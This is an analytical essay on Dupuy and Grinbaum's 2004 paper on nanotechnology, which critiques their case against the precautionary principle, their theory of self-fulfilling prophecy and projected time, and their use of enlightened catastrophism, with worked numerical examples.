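# Dupuy and Grinbaum's 2004 paper on nanotechnology and enlightened catastrophism

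## What the paper is and why it rejects the usual tools of risk assessment

*Living with Uncertainty: Toward the Ongoing Normative Assessment of Nanotechnology*, by the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy and the physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum, is about the choices a society faces over technologies whose effects nobody can predict. Dupuy and Grinbaum argue that probability calculus and scenario planning fail for such technologies, and so does the precautionary principle, the rule that lack of scientific certainty must not delay proportionate measures against grave or irreversible damage. They instead propose ongoing normative assessment, in which people keep revising both a public image of the future and the norms by which they judge it. Part of the practice is to treat a catastrophe as fated, so that people act to prevent it.

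The paper appeared on pages 4 to 25 of *Techné: Research in Philosophy and Technology*, volume 8, number 2. The PDF of the issue is dated Winter 2004, and the web version Spring 2005. Grinbaum is listed first on the contents page but second on the article itself. The issue, *Nanotech Challenges, Part 1* (2004), was a special issue produced jointly with *Hyle*, a journal for philosophers of chemistry. In their editorial, Schummer and Baird (2004) report that the response to their call for papers forced them to split the project into two parts.

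Dupuy and Grinbaum were both at the École Polytechnique in France. Dupuy came to philosophy from mathematics and logic, and has also taught at Stanford for decades. In his Stanford profile, he dates his work on catastrophe from 2001 and describes it as a search for a position beyond both fatalism and complacency. Grinbaum studied theoretical physics in St Petersburg before taking a doctorate at the École Polytechnique. He now works at the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, and chairs its ethics committee for digital technologies, according to the CCNE, the French national ethics committee.

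The doctrine behind the proposal comes from Dupuy's 2002 book *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, published in the aftermath of the September 11 attacks and translated into English as *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022). Enlightened catastrophism, or "enlightened doomsaying" in the translation, is the view that we should treat a catastrophe as fated in order to avert it. In *Making Catastrophe 'Possible'*, a review of the translation, Childs quotes both parts of this view, that catastrophes are "ineluctable" and that one predicts them "so that they will not come true".

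Dupuy and Grinbaum's *Techné* paper presents the doctrine of enlightened catastrophism without using the phrase, and it leaves Dupuy's 2002 book out of a reference list that includes five of his other works. A year earlier, Dupuy (2003) had made largely the same case against precaution, often in the same sentences, in *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé*, which names the doctrine and cites the book. He wrote there that a useful image of catastrophe must be repulsive enough and credible enough to make people block the catastrophe, and the later paper repeats this formula almost word for word.

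### Why nanotechnology was the test case

Dupuy and Grinbaum examine what Karl Popper called a "metaphysical research program", the untestable assumptions about the world that guide a line of research. Their target is the programme behind NBIC convergence, the expected merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. In their view, the ideas that drive a technology have ethical consequences whether or not anyone builds the machines. Histories of nanotechnology often begin with a 1959 talk in which the physicist Richard Feynman imagined building substances atom by atom. Dupuy and Grinbaum see no new ethical problem in that, since chemists have been rearranging atoms for two centuries. They concede that most products when they wrote were nanomaterials, whose dangers are a matter of toxicity, but they set these aside.

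Dupuy and Grinbaum trace the programme to a lecture that the mathematician John von Neumann gave at Caltech in 1948. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown that a finite network of idealised neurons can carry out any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in words. In *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann accepted the result but doubted its value for very complex behaviour. It is possible to describe how a brain recognises triangles, though the description grows as curved, broken or shaded triangles are included. Nobody could describe visual analogy in general in a practical amount of space, and the simplest account of it might be the wiring of the visual brain itself. Dupuy and Grinbaum conclude that in such cases an engineer has to build a structure and find out what it does, rather than design it to meet a specification.

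The same lecture dealt with machines that build machines. Organisms reproduce without becoming simpler, and over long periods of evolution they have become more complex, even though a builder would seem to need more complexity than its product, since it must contain both a plan of the product and the means to carry it out. Von Neumann showed how a machine could reproduce without becoming simpler. One component builds whatever an instruction describes, another copies the instruction, and a controller inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it. If the instruction describes the whole machine, the machine duplicates itself, including the instruction. A change in the instruction then acts somewhat like a mutation. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was interested in the threshold above which evolution becomes possible, since crystals also replicate but do not grow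 in complexity.

Dupuy and Grinbaum combine these two ideas. Above a certain level of complexity, they write, a structure is simpler than any description of its properties, and its builder will be as helpless before it as people are before complex natural phenomena. Engineers of the future will know they have succeeded when "they are surprised by their own creations". Anyone who wants to fabricate life must want to be surprised in this way, since living things can make themselves more complex. Humans would therefore lose control of their creations by design, even without an accident or an attack.

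Von Neumann's lecture only partly supports this conclusion. He made his remark about description tentatively, and it concerned the brain, which he discussed separately from self-reproduction. His self-reproducing machine is predictable as long as its instruction stays intact, and he expected most alterations to be lethal. For the prophecy of the helpless builder, Dupuy and Grinbaum cite an earlier book by Dupuy. Their laboratory example also fits poorly, because it shows scientists using biology to gain control. In November 2003 scientists in Israel used DNA as a scaffold to assemble transistors from carbon nanotubes, and one of them admired how the DNA determines where the nanotubes sit. The claim describes an ambition better than it describes laboratory practice, and Dupuy and Grinbaum say the ambition is what they care about.

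Dupuy and Grinbaum take their reason to worry about the NBIC programme from Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958). Arendt contrasted making, which ends in a planned product, with acting, which begins a process whose outcome nobody can foresee. She argued that modern scientists had begun to act into nature by starting processes that would never have occurred without them, some of them irreversible. Dupuy and Grinbaum think this describes the NBIC programme exactly.

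Dupuy and Grinbaum take a dilemma from the German philosopher Hans Jonas. Our technologies may have such enormous consequences that we have an absolute duty to foresee them and choose accordingly. But the complexity that makes the consequences so grave also makes them unforeseeable, and by the ethical principle "ought implies can", nobody has a duty to do the impossible. They conclude that no available moral theory is adequate, including consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, a talk at Stanford in April 2005, however, Dupuy used the same dilemma to argue that high stakes leave us no choice but consequentialism.

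The strength of the dilemma depends on what counts as foresight. Nobody can fulfil a duty to know what will happen, but people fulfil a duty to form the best estimate they can and act on it every day. The dilemma's force therefore depends largely on whether existing tools can produce estimates worth acting on, and Dupuy and Grinbaum attack the precautionary principle on this point.

### The case against the precautionary principle

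Dupuy and Grinbaum take their wording of the precautionary principle from the Barnier law, a French environmental statute of 1995. It says that the absence of certainty, "given the current state of scientific and technological knowledge", must not delay effective and proportionate measures, at an economically acceptable cost, against a risk of grave and irreversible damage to the environment. They see a tension in the text between economic calculation and the admission that the figures are missing. Nobody can say what response is proportionate to an unknown damage, or what adequate prevention would cost. They consider this objection almost too easy, and make the more serious one that the principle rests on a mistaken idea of the uncertainty involved.

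In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. An insurer who knows how often houses burn down faces a risk, because observed frequencies provide a probability. Without such frequencies, the decision-maker faces uncertainty. An official French report of 2000 made much the same distinction when it assigned prevention to "known" risks and precaution to "potential" ones.

According to Dupuy and Grinbaum, economists had by then long abandoned the division. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage defined probability in terms of choices instead of frequencies. On his account, a person who chooses coherently among gambles behaves as if they had definite probabilities in mind, whatever the evidence. Someone who lacks a probability assigns one and revises it by Bayes' rule as information comes in. This approach, known as Bayesianism, treats all uncertainty as epistemic,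 meaning that it is due to what an agent does not know. The calculation is then the same as the insurer's, and precaution becomes ordinary prevention backed by cost-benefit analysis.

Dupuy and Grinbaum contrast this with a singular event, for which past experience offers no guide. They say that future catastrophes are singular events, and that the uncertainty about them is objective but not random like the fall of a die. The *Techné* paper offers little defence of this claim. Dupuy defended it more fully in the Stanford talk, where he argued that small early fluctuations in a technical system can grow through feedback and send it in a direction nobody could have foreseen. He added that some forecasts make themselves false. For example, if traders knew when a bubble would burst, it would burst at once.

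The argument in both texts concerns tipping points, thresholds beyond which a system abruptly drops into a very different state. Far from the threshold, cost-benefit analysis is trivial because little can go wrong, which is why humanity could ignore its effect on the environment for centuries. Near the threshold, Dupuy and Grinbaum say, the analysis becomes meaningless, and the only thing that matters is to stay out of the critical zone, whatever that takes. Dupuy also wrote in 2003 that we do not know where the thresholds are.

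Finally, they argue that the principle defeats itself. One standard logic of knowledge includes the axiom that if I do not know something, I know that I do not know it. They think the Barnier wording presupposes this, since a regulator has to recognise that certainty is lacking. But if people can be unaware of their own ignorance, nobody can tell whether the conditions for applying the principle hold. They add that more research may not help, because it sometimes uncovers hidden complexities and leaves the decision-maker less certain.

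### How well the case stands up

Savage designed subjective probability to work without frequencies, so it applies to one-off events as readily as to dice. It also applies to tipping points, because a sudden jump in the outcome can be assigned a probability like anything else. To do this, a Bayesian needs a probability distribution over where the threshold lies.

Suppose an industry operates at level 50 on some scale of pressure on an ecosystem, and that no threshold lies below that level. Expanding to level 60 would bring in €40 million. Crossing the threshold would cost €500 million. The verdict depends on what the analyst assumes about the threshold:

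| Assumption about the threshold | Chance of crossing it | Expected loss | Net result of expanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lies at exactly 75 | 0% | €0 | +€40 million |
| It is equally likely to lie anywhere from 50 to 100 | 20% | €100 million | −€60 million |
| It is equally likely to lie anywhere from 50 to 450 | 2.5% | €12.5 million | +€27.5 million |

An analyst who uses a single best guess of 75, the midpoint between 50 and 100, recommends expansion, while one who spreads the probability over the same range recommends staying put. The second analyst reaches the advice to keep away from the critical zone through a cost-benefit calculation, the tool that Dupuy and Grinbaum call meaningless there. By the same calculation, keeping away "at any cost" goes too far if the loss is below €200 million, because expansion then pays given a 20% chance of crossing the threshold. A study that revealed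 for certain whether the threshold lay below 60 would be worth up to €32 million, because there is an 80% chance that it would clear the way to a gain of €40 million.

Bayesians can also accept that research sometimes increases uncertainty. A doctor who is 95% sure that a patient is healthy may be only 50% sure after an abnormal test. Dupuy and Grinbaum are mistaken to call this inconceivable when the uncertainty is epistemic.

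Their objection has force in the last row of the table. The example gives the analyst no basis for choosing between 100 and 450 as the upper end of the range, and the recommendation flips when the upper end passes 175. Records of house fires would soon correct a bad assumption, but when nobody has ever crossed a threshold, the first decisive correction may be the catastrophe. Bayesian arithmetic still works for singular events, but its answer may be little more than the analyst's starting assumption expressed as a number.

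The charge that the rule defeats itself is weaker. Under the Barnier wording, officials may not use a lack of certainty to justify delay. An official who is wrongly certain that a product is safe will never think of invoking the rule. This is a real gap, but it does not make the rule self-contradictory. Bayesians have a similar gap, since they can only assign probabilities to possibilities they have thought of.

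### Hansson's answer in the same issue

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), agrees with Dupuy and Grinbaum that standard risk analysis has little to offer the debate on nanotechnology, but he responds differently. He uses the term "great uncertainty" for situations in which people lack more than probabilities. They may also not know what their options are, what could follow from them, which experts to trust or how to value the outcomes. Debate in these situations relies on what he calls mere possibility arguments, such as that nanotechnology should be stopped because it *can* lead to mind control, or that it should continue because it *can* lead to devices that clear arteries.

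Such arguments are sometimes sound. If someone in an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to their head for fun, "it can be loaded" is reason enough to stop them. But one can invent an unlimited number of such arguments for and against almost any action, so Hansson offers two tests. The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite result that is at least as plausible and important. For example, implants that could control behaviour might also restore movement to disabled people. The test of alternative causes is to check whether the result is just as plausible without the technology. The argument that nanotechnology could create a "nano divide" between rich and poor fails this second test, because any useful new technology could open a similar gap.

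Dupuy and Grinbaum's own fear is a possibility argument of this type, and they offer no comparable way to decide which imagined catastrophes deserve attention. Hansson's tests weaken the argument somewhat. Dupuy had written in 2003 that nanotechnology would probably help people capture solar energy and so avoid some of the energy and climate dangers he feared, which is a weighty alternative effect. There is also an alternative cause, since biologists could set off self-organising processes without nanotechnology. The fear is therefore a stronger argument against the wider NBIC programme than against nanotechnology in particular.

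Hansson (2011), in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, built the two tests into a five-step procedure that also includes a scientific check of each argument and a judgement of how serious it is. Possibilities count as more serious when they are novel, have no limits in space or time, or interfere with complex systems. A self-organising process that nobody could call back would rank high on every count, so Hansson could treat it as a grave possibility and plan for it without regarding it as inevitable.

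## How a prediction can take account of its own effects

Besides thresholds and missing data, Dupuy and Grinbaum have a separate reason to distrust ordinary forecasts of technology. The societies that make these forecasts also fund, buy and ban the technologies, and they base those decisions partly on the forecasts. A report that predicts a boom in nanotechnology may attract the investment that produces one, and a report that predicts a disaster may lead to a moratorium. Society is therefore an observer-participant, meaning that it belongs to and influences the system it predicts.

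Dupuy and Grinbaum treat the observer-participant as one component of a larger system made up of technology and society. An observer of a physical system, by contrast, can watch it develop from outside. They complain that analysts who do consider human decisions usually treat them as an outside input, which leaves out people's motives. People base their decisions on the future they expect, and those decisions affect what actually happens.

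### Three ways of anticipating the future

Dupuy and Grinbaum distinguish three methods. The first, forecasting, treats a human system as if it were purely physical and leaves out human decisions, including those the forecast provokes. Dupuy and Grinbaum accept it wherever the prediction plainly has no effect on the outcome, as when an astronomer predicts an eclipse.

The scenario method, or *Prospective*, goes back to the 1950s, when Gaston Berger coined the French term. Its users describe several possible futures and ask how each depends on what people choose. The philosopher Bertrand de Jouvenel held that there could be no science of the future, because there are no facts about it yet. Dupuy and Grinbaum object that scenario planners confuse two reasons for having many scenarios: the future is undecided, and we are ignorant of it. Both can apply at once, as when a government doesn't know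 how toxic a material is and hasn't decided whether to ban it. Dupuy and Grinbaum's stronger objection is that the method ignores how the scenarios affect the people who read them.

They call the third method prophecy, in a secular, technical sense. The prophet looks for a prediction that will still come true after people hear it and react to it. In his Stanford talk, Dupuy gave French economic planning under Pierre Massé as his best example. The planners used research and consultation to find an image of the future that was attractive, and credible enough for people to bring it about. But prophecy announces only one future, so people can't learn from it what would have happened under a different policy.

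### Occurring time, projected time and the fixed point

The paper has a diagram for each picture of time. Occurring time, which goes with the scenario method, is a decision tree in which the past is fixed and the future branches at each choice. Projected time is a loop between the past and the future. One arrow, for causal production, runs from the past to the future, and the other, for expectation and reaction, runs back. The loop closes at what Dupuy and Grinbaum call the fixed point, where people's reaction to the future they expect produces that future.

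Suppose a forecaster announces that a share *x* of households will adopt a new device, and this announcement leads a share 0.2 + 0.6*x* to adopt it. An announcement of 20% produces 32% adoption, and an announcement of 80% produces 68%. The announcement comes true only if *x* = 0.2 + 0.6*x*, so 0.4*x* = 0.2 and *x* = 0.5, or 50%.

This idea was fifty years old when Dupuy and Grinbaum wrote, but their reference list does not include the papers that introduced the mathematics. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied a market in which suppliers react to a published price forecast. In the same year, Herbert Simon studied how election polls affect elections. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that both used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to prove that a correct public prediction exists if the reaction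 to it is continuous and bounded. For a single number such as an adoption rate, the proof can be drawn as a square graph of the actual rate against the announced rate, with each running from 0 to 100%. Any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the two rates are equal.

Whether a correct public prediction is possible depends on how people respond to it. Suppose 80% of drivers take the motorway when the radio predicts that fewer than half will, and only 20% take it otherwise. No announcement of the motorway's share can then be correct. If drivers differ in how readily they switch, the share taking the motorway may change gradually with the prediction instead of jumping, and there is again a fixed point, where the predicted and actual shares match. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public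 prediction may not exist in otherwise well-behaved economies unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

A situation can also have more than one fixed point. In a bank run, depositors do what they expect others to do, so an announcement that nearly everyone will withdraw can come true, and so can an announcement that hardly anyone will. Dupuy and Grinbaum say that a description of the future is acceptable only if it is a fixed point, but both announcements pass this test. Anyone choosing between them needs another standard, such as which future is better.

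### Where projected time came from

Dupuy developed projected time through Newcomb's problem, the subject of his 1992 paper *Two Temporalities, Two Rationalities*. In this problem, a transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A highly reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it foresaw that you would take that box alone.

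People who take both boxes reason that the contents are already settled, so taking both brings an extra $1,000 either way. People who take one box reason that the predictor has probably foreseen whatever they choose. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers can expect $990,000 on average and two-boxers $11,000. A one-boxer can say, "If I were to take both, the opaque box would have been empty." On this view, the past depends counterfactually on the choice, meaning that a different choice would have implied a different past, even though the choice doesn't cause anything in the past.

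Dupuy (1994), in *Temps et rationalité*, found a similar pattern in behavior that economists call irrational, including the sunk cost fallacy and weakness of will. In his account, people who behave this way credit themselves with power over the past and observe themselves as if from outside. In a 2000 paper on "projected equilibrium", he applied projected time to games in which players predict one another perfectly. He conjectured that such games have exactly one solution, and that no other outcome would make one player better off without hurting another.

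Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2014), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, proved these conjectures for a class of games. In one of their examples, Peter can walk away, which leaves him and Mary with 0 each, or he can trust her. Mary can then cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and leaves him with -1. In standard game theory Mary would cheat, so Peter walks away. Fourny and colleagues instead ask which outcomes could still occur if they were predicted. If Peter predicted that Mary would cheat, he would walk away and she would never get the chance, so they rule out that outcome. Peter then has a choice between 0 and 1, so he trusts Mary, and she cooperates as predicted.

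The weak point is Mary's last move. Peter has already trusted her by then, and she would gain by cheating. She cooperates only because she reasons like a one-boxer and regards cheating as inconsistent with the trust he has shown. The proof assumes that everybody reasons this way and knows that everybody else does. It also covers only finite games in which players see all earlier moves, nothing happens by chance and nobody is indifferent between two outcomes. A society arguing about nanotechnology is far from meeting these assumptions. Fourny (2019) reports in *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* that the corresponding equilibrium does not always exist for games in normal form, which list strategies instead of a sequence of moves.

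### Does Breuer's theorem show that society cannot predict itself?

Dupuy and Grinbaum also argue that an observer-participant faces a limit that research cannot remove. They cite a theorem from Breuer's *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995), which states that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The theorem holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they develop deterministically or randomly.

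If a notebook is the only record in a room, and two arrangements of the room leave the same words in it, nobody can tell from the notebook which arrangement is real. To avoid this, the notebook would need a different entry for every arrangement of the whole room, but it is only part of that room. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), every nontrivial case includes at least one pair of states that an inside observer cannot tell apart.

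Dupuy and Grinbaum then say that one can "prove mathematically" that society cannot make any certain predictions about its own future state. They do not give the proof, and Breuer's theorem does not supply it. The theorem concerns complete knowledge of the present, which a prediction about one feature of the future may not require. If every possible state of a closed system leads to the same state of rest, an observer inside the system could predict that state of rest with certainty without being able to tell all the present states apart. The theorem also applies to astronomers, who are part of the solar system and predict eclipses very well, so it cannot explain why a society is harder to predict than an eclipse.

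A better argument starts from the fact that forecasters reveal their predictions. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes a box, which anyone could build, that flashes red when told it will flash green and green when told it will flash red. If a predictor has to tell the box which color it will flash, the prediction will be wrong as long as the box works, no matter how much computing power the predictor has and even if the laws of nature are deterministic. Ismael adds that nobody inside a universe could gather enough information to predict everything in it, because they could never establish that their information was complete.

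The box's reaction has no fixed point. Political decisions can work the same way. A forecast that parliament will ban a product might spur its makers to defeat the ban, while a forecast that parliament will not ban it might spur campaigners to win one. A forecaster may be able to avoid this problem by announcing a probability. If announcing a probability *q* of a ban makes the real probability 0.8 − 0.6*q*, then an announcement of 50% is correct. Ismael's argument rules out correct public predictions only for some kinds of reaction, which is a narrower conclusion than the one Dupuy and Grinbaum draw.

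### How a limited predictor could find the fixed point

Observer-participants can find their system's fixed point even if they can never fully know the system. In the adoption example, the forecaster needs only a rough version of the rule that links announcements to adoption. A forecaster who mistakes the 0.6 for 0.5 will announce 40%, and 44% of households will adopt the device. If the forecaster then announces 44%, 46.4% will adopt it, and the error shrinks by two-fifths each time. The continual revision that Dupuy and Grinbaum recommend would work well here, provided that the rule stays the same.

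Revising a forecast can also make it less accurate. Suppose people react so strongly against a forecast that the actual rate near the middle of the range is 1.2 − 1.4*x*. The fixed point is still 50%, but announcing 60% produces 36%, announcing 36% produces about 70%, and the errors keep growing. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model has to know the whole reaction, including how far people believe the forecast, and so may never find the correct prediction even though it exists.

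Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives a more hopeful answer. A learning algorithm can efficiently find predictions that match outcomes on average, partly by randomising. It doesn't need to know the reaction in advance, and it works even if the reaction has sudden jumps. In the motorway example, a radio station could predict a 49% share on half of all days, chosen at random, and 51% on the rest. The actual share would be 80% on the days with the 49% prediction and 20% on the others. The predictions and the outcomes would both average 50%, but each prediction would be wrong by 31 percentage points. Perdomo proves that predictions can pass a wide range of such averaged tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

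Learning of this kind also requires many repetitions, because the error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. A hospital that predicts heart disease can learn from thousands of patients how its predictions change their treatment. Dupuy and Grinbaum write about singular events, which have no such records. Their predictor would have to work out society's reaction from theory or from society's reactions to other warnings, and would have little chance to correct a mistake.

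### Does the method need a new metaphysics?

Dupuy and Grinbaum say that a successful predictive theory of society and its technology cannot operate in occurring time. The adoption forecast is a counterexample. The forecaster works out what would follow from announcing 20%, 50% or 80%, then chooses the announcement that would come true. Each possible announcement is a branch of an ordinary decision tree. Grunberg and Modigliani's market and Perdomo's algorithm also work in occurring time.

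The counterfactual dependence of the past on the future does not require a loop in time either. If 70% of households had been going to adopt the device, a good forecaster would have announced 70%. Likewise, if no storm had been coming, the barometer would not have fallen. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, trace the two answers to Newcomb's problem to different assumptions about how the choice and the prediction depend on each other. Fourny and colleagues similarly treat counterfactual dependence as a statistical relation that ignores the direction of time, and deny that anyone changes the past.

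Dupuy and Grinbaum hold that the future can be real even if people have free will. Many people think that if I am free to act otherwise tomorrow, there can be no truth today about what I will do. Dupuy and Grinbaum call this inference "a sheer logical fallacy" but do not show why. In the Stanford talk, Dupuy conceded that a proof would take "hard philosophical work" and referred listeners to his earlier writings.

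They are probably right about the inference. If it is true today that John will repay his debt tomorrow, it follows that he will repay it, but not that he has to. The statement may be true today only because of what John will freely do tomorrow. This defends the modest view that there are facts about the future, but it does not support the stronger claim that projected time requires. In the talk, Dupuy said that in projected time any event that is not part of the present or the future is impossible, so if John is not going to repay his debt, he cannot.

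Projected time might add motivation to act. Guggenberger (2017), in *Enlightened Doomsaying*, summarises Dupuy's view that people will never agree on a serious common strategy against catastrophe as long as they see the future as only a set of possibilities. This psychological claim could be true even if time has the structure of an ordinary decision tree.

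## The method: living with a catastrophe treated as inevitable

Dupuy and Grinbaum think two cognitive barriers keep people from acting to prevent a future disaster. One is an aversion to not knowing, which they believe paralyses people when past experience offers no guide. The other is an inability to believe the worst will happen, even when people know it will. They designed ongoing normative assessment to overcome both.

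### Ellsberg's urns and the aversion to not knowing

Their evidence for the aversion is a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Urn A contains ten red balls and ten black balls. Urn B also contains twenty balls, some red and some black, but you aren't told how many of each. You pick an urn and bet on the colour of a ball drawn from it. Ellsberg put the problem to a group of leading economists and found support for his view that people may strictly prefer urn A.

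Suppose you prefer urn A whichever colour you bet on. Preferring it for red implies that you put the chance of drawing red from urn B below 50%, and preferring it for black implies the same about black. But every ball in urn B is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%. No set of probabilities fits your choices, which is a problem for Savage's account of coherent choice.

Dupuy and Grinbaum write that anyone who works out the probabilities will inevitably choose urn B. This is wrong and contradicts their earlier remark that someone who thinks the colours are equally likely will be indifferent between the urns. Urn B is better only for a person who thinks one colour is more common in it and can bet on that colour. Someone who knows nothing about the urn has no reason to think one colour is more common. The paradox remains, because Savage's theory cannot explain a strict preference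 for urn A in either case.

Ellsberg's urn experiment doesn't fully support the inference Dupuy and Grinbaum draw from it. His subjects disliked unknown odds but still chose an urn. Dupuy and Grinbaum infer that people who are also free to do nothing will do nothing, but they cite no experiment for that step. Aversion to unknown odds could even make people more cautious, because they may refuse a new technology if they see it as the option with unknown odds.

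### Knowing without believing

Dupuy and Grinbaum think disbelief is at least as great an obstacle as uncertainty. They cite the English researcher David Fleming, who proposed an "inverse principle of risk evaluation": a community tends to recognise a risk only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. In his 2005 Stanford talk, Dupuy added the example of the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible.

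In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy applies the idea to climate change. Scientists had been warning of it for more than 25 years, and about half of the uncertainty in their temperature forecasts came from not knowing what people would do about emissions. He finds it absurd to suppose that people fail to act because they don't know how they would react to the forecast.

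People may also fail to act for other reasons, though. A factory owner may fully believe that emissions will do terrible damage and keep emitting anyway, because stopping alone would be expensive and would barely change the outcome. Believing in the damage more vividly would not affect that calculation. And if, as Fleming's principle holds, people recognise the risks they think they can solve, showing them a solution may work better than the remedy Dupuy and Grinbaum emphasise, which is telling them that disaster is inevitable.

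### One image to bring about and one to prevent

Dupuy and Grinbaum want society to use research and public deliberation to produce two images of the future, one "sufficiently optimistic to be desirable" and one "sufficiently catastrophic to be repulsive." Both must be credible enough that people take the actions that bring about the first future and prevent the second.

The optimistic formula comes from an account of French economic planning. In the Stanford talk, Dupuy quoted a 1996 book in which the economist Roger Guesnerie described the planners' aim in almost exactly these words. Dupuy presented the catastrophic formula as his own reversal of Guesnerie's. Dupuy and Grinbaum use both formulas in the *Techné* paper without mentioning Guesnerie or the planners. In his 2020 essay, *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, Dupuy calls the optimistic formula the watchword of the French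 five-year plan, although his earlier quotation shows that he took it from an economist writing decades later.

People won't believe an image of the future that is too rosy, and one that is irreparably catastrophic will paralyse them. A prediction made very early is not credible because nobody can yet see the event clearly, while one made very late describes something that nobody can change. Dupuy and Grinbaum don't explain how to recognise the right moment for a prediction, which is hardest for an event without precedent.

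### Continual revision and moral luck

The assessment is "ongoing" because each forecast changes how people behave, so forecasters have to keep revising their forecasts. It is "normative" because people apply their existing norms for judging the future to new facts, and those facts lead them to change the norms.

Dupuy and Grinbaum defend this second kind of revision with the idea of moral luck, that the moral judgement of an act can depend on results the agent did not control. They begin with a bet on a ball drawn from an urn. Two-thirds of the balls are black and one-third are white, so you should bet on black every time, and your bet was still rational if a white ball comes out. They then describe a man who drives home drunk, brakes too late at a red light and skids over a pedestrian crossing. If the crossing is empty, he only gets a fright, but if a child is there, he kills the child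 and is judged more harshly, both legally and morally. Dupuy and Grinbaum think that humanity's choice of technological development resembles the drive home, since we will know how to judge it only from the outcome.

The contrast is less sharp than Dupuy and Grinbaum suggest. One can judge both drunk drivers equally reckless, just as one can regret a lost bet without thinking it foolish. The driver must also decide whether to start the car before he knows the outcome, so only the risk can guide him. Dupuy and Grinbaum reply that people can at least anticipate that later generations will judge them by what happens, and should make sure nobody ever has to say "too late". A cost-benefit analyst could give similar advice by assigning a very high cost to irreversible disasters.

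Judging by results has its own dangers. Dupuy (2010), in *Penser les événements extrêmes*, recalls that Adolf Eichmann's lawyer described his client's crimes as acts that win medals for the victors and send the losers to the gallows. Revising norms after events can carry a similar risk, since survivors may lower their standards to suit the world they are left with. Dupuy himself says that a catastrophe soon seems normal once it has happened. He and Grinbaum offer no test for telling moral progress from resignation.

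### Why a successful warning looks false

Dupuy illustrates the catastrophic image with a parable by the philosopher Günther Anders. Noah is tired of giving warnings nobody takes seriously, so he puts on mourning clothes and tells a crowd that he is mourning them, because a flood will kill them the next day. That evening a carpenter offers to help him build the ark so that the prediction "may become false".

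If people believe a prophecy of disaster and act on it, they prevent the disaster and the prophecy is false. If the prophet promises safety, people relax, the disaster happens and the promise is false. So neither an unqualified prediction of disaster nor one of safety is a fixed point, meaning a prediction that stays true once people react to it.

Ordinary warnings avoid this problem. In the 2020 essay, Dupuy gives the example of Bison Futé, a French traffic service that announces how bad the roads will be if drivers don't change their plans. If they do and the roads stay clear, the service was not wrong, because it described what would otherwise have happened. Anders's carpenter seems to take Noah's words as this kind of warning, since he evidently thinks the deaths can still be avoided.

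Dupuy considers conditional warnings too weak for the greatest dangers. In *The War That Must Not Occur*, he argues that if a catastrophe is merely possible, its non-occurrence is "equally possible", and people will not be motivated enough to delay it. But two outcomes can both be possible without being equally likely, and people do prepare for disasters they consider merely possible, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance.

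In the *Techné* paper, Dupuy and Grinbaum try to escape the paradox by giving the catastrophe a "vanishing, but non-zero weight" in the future. Without any weight, the catastrophe would give people nothing to react to. They insist that the weight is not the catastrophe's objective probability and is unrelated to its frequency.

Dupuy has since explained the weight in different ways. In 2005 he said that the catastrophic formula refutes itself unless one adds "barring an accident", and he gave the accident a small probability, ε. The warning then works with probability 1 − ε because it fails with probability ε. In 2020 he denied that the weight could be a probability, because probabilities apply to alternatives and a necessary future has none. The catastrophe and its absence both belong to that future, much as a court's published opinion can include a dissent that contradicts it. This comparison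 doesn't explain what makes one weight smaller than another, or how much effort a given weight justifies.

Dupuy and Grinbaum give one practical example of someone who calls a disaster inevitable while working to prevent it. In March 2004 Sir John Stevens, the head of London's Metropolitan Police, said that his officers had stopped terrorist attacks, that it was inevitable that one would get through, and that his job was to make sure it didn't. These statements are consistent under ordinary probability. If each of 50 plots has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%, yet the police have good reason to try to stop every one. Stevens could also learn from earlier plots, which is impossible with the singular events that worry Dupuy and Grinbaum.

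### What happens if the weight is a probability

Dupuy and Grinbaum reject treating the weight as a probability, but doing so shows what their solution would require. Suppose a disaster has an 80% chance of happening if nobody expects it, and forecasters announce a risk *q*. The actual risk might then be 0.8(1 − *q*) if people react mildly, or 0.8/(1 + 1000*q*) if they react very strongly to even a faint warning.

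| Announced risk | Actual risk with a mild reaction | Actual risk with a strong reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 79.9% | 40% |
| 2.8% | 77.8% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 72% | 0.8% |
| 44.4% | 44.4% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 0.1% |

With the mild reaction, the announced and actual risks match only at about 44%. The forecast is then correct, but the disaster is almost as likely as not. With the strong reaction, in which an announced risk of one in a thousand halves the danger, they match at about 3%. For them to match at 0.1% with a reaction of the same form, an announced risk of about one in 800,000 would have to halve the danger. A "vanishing" weight therefore requires people to respond dramatically to almost imperceptible warnings, whereas Dupuy and Grinbaum start from the premise that people ignore even clear ones.

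In the mild case, accuracy also conflicts with safety. Announcing that disaster is certain would remove the risk entirely, but the announcement would be false. Forecasters who care only about preventing the disaster have a reason to exaggerate, at least while people still believe them.

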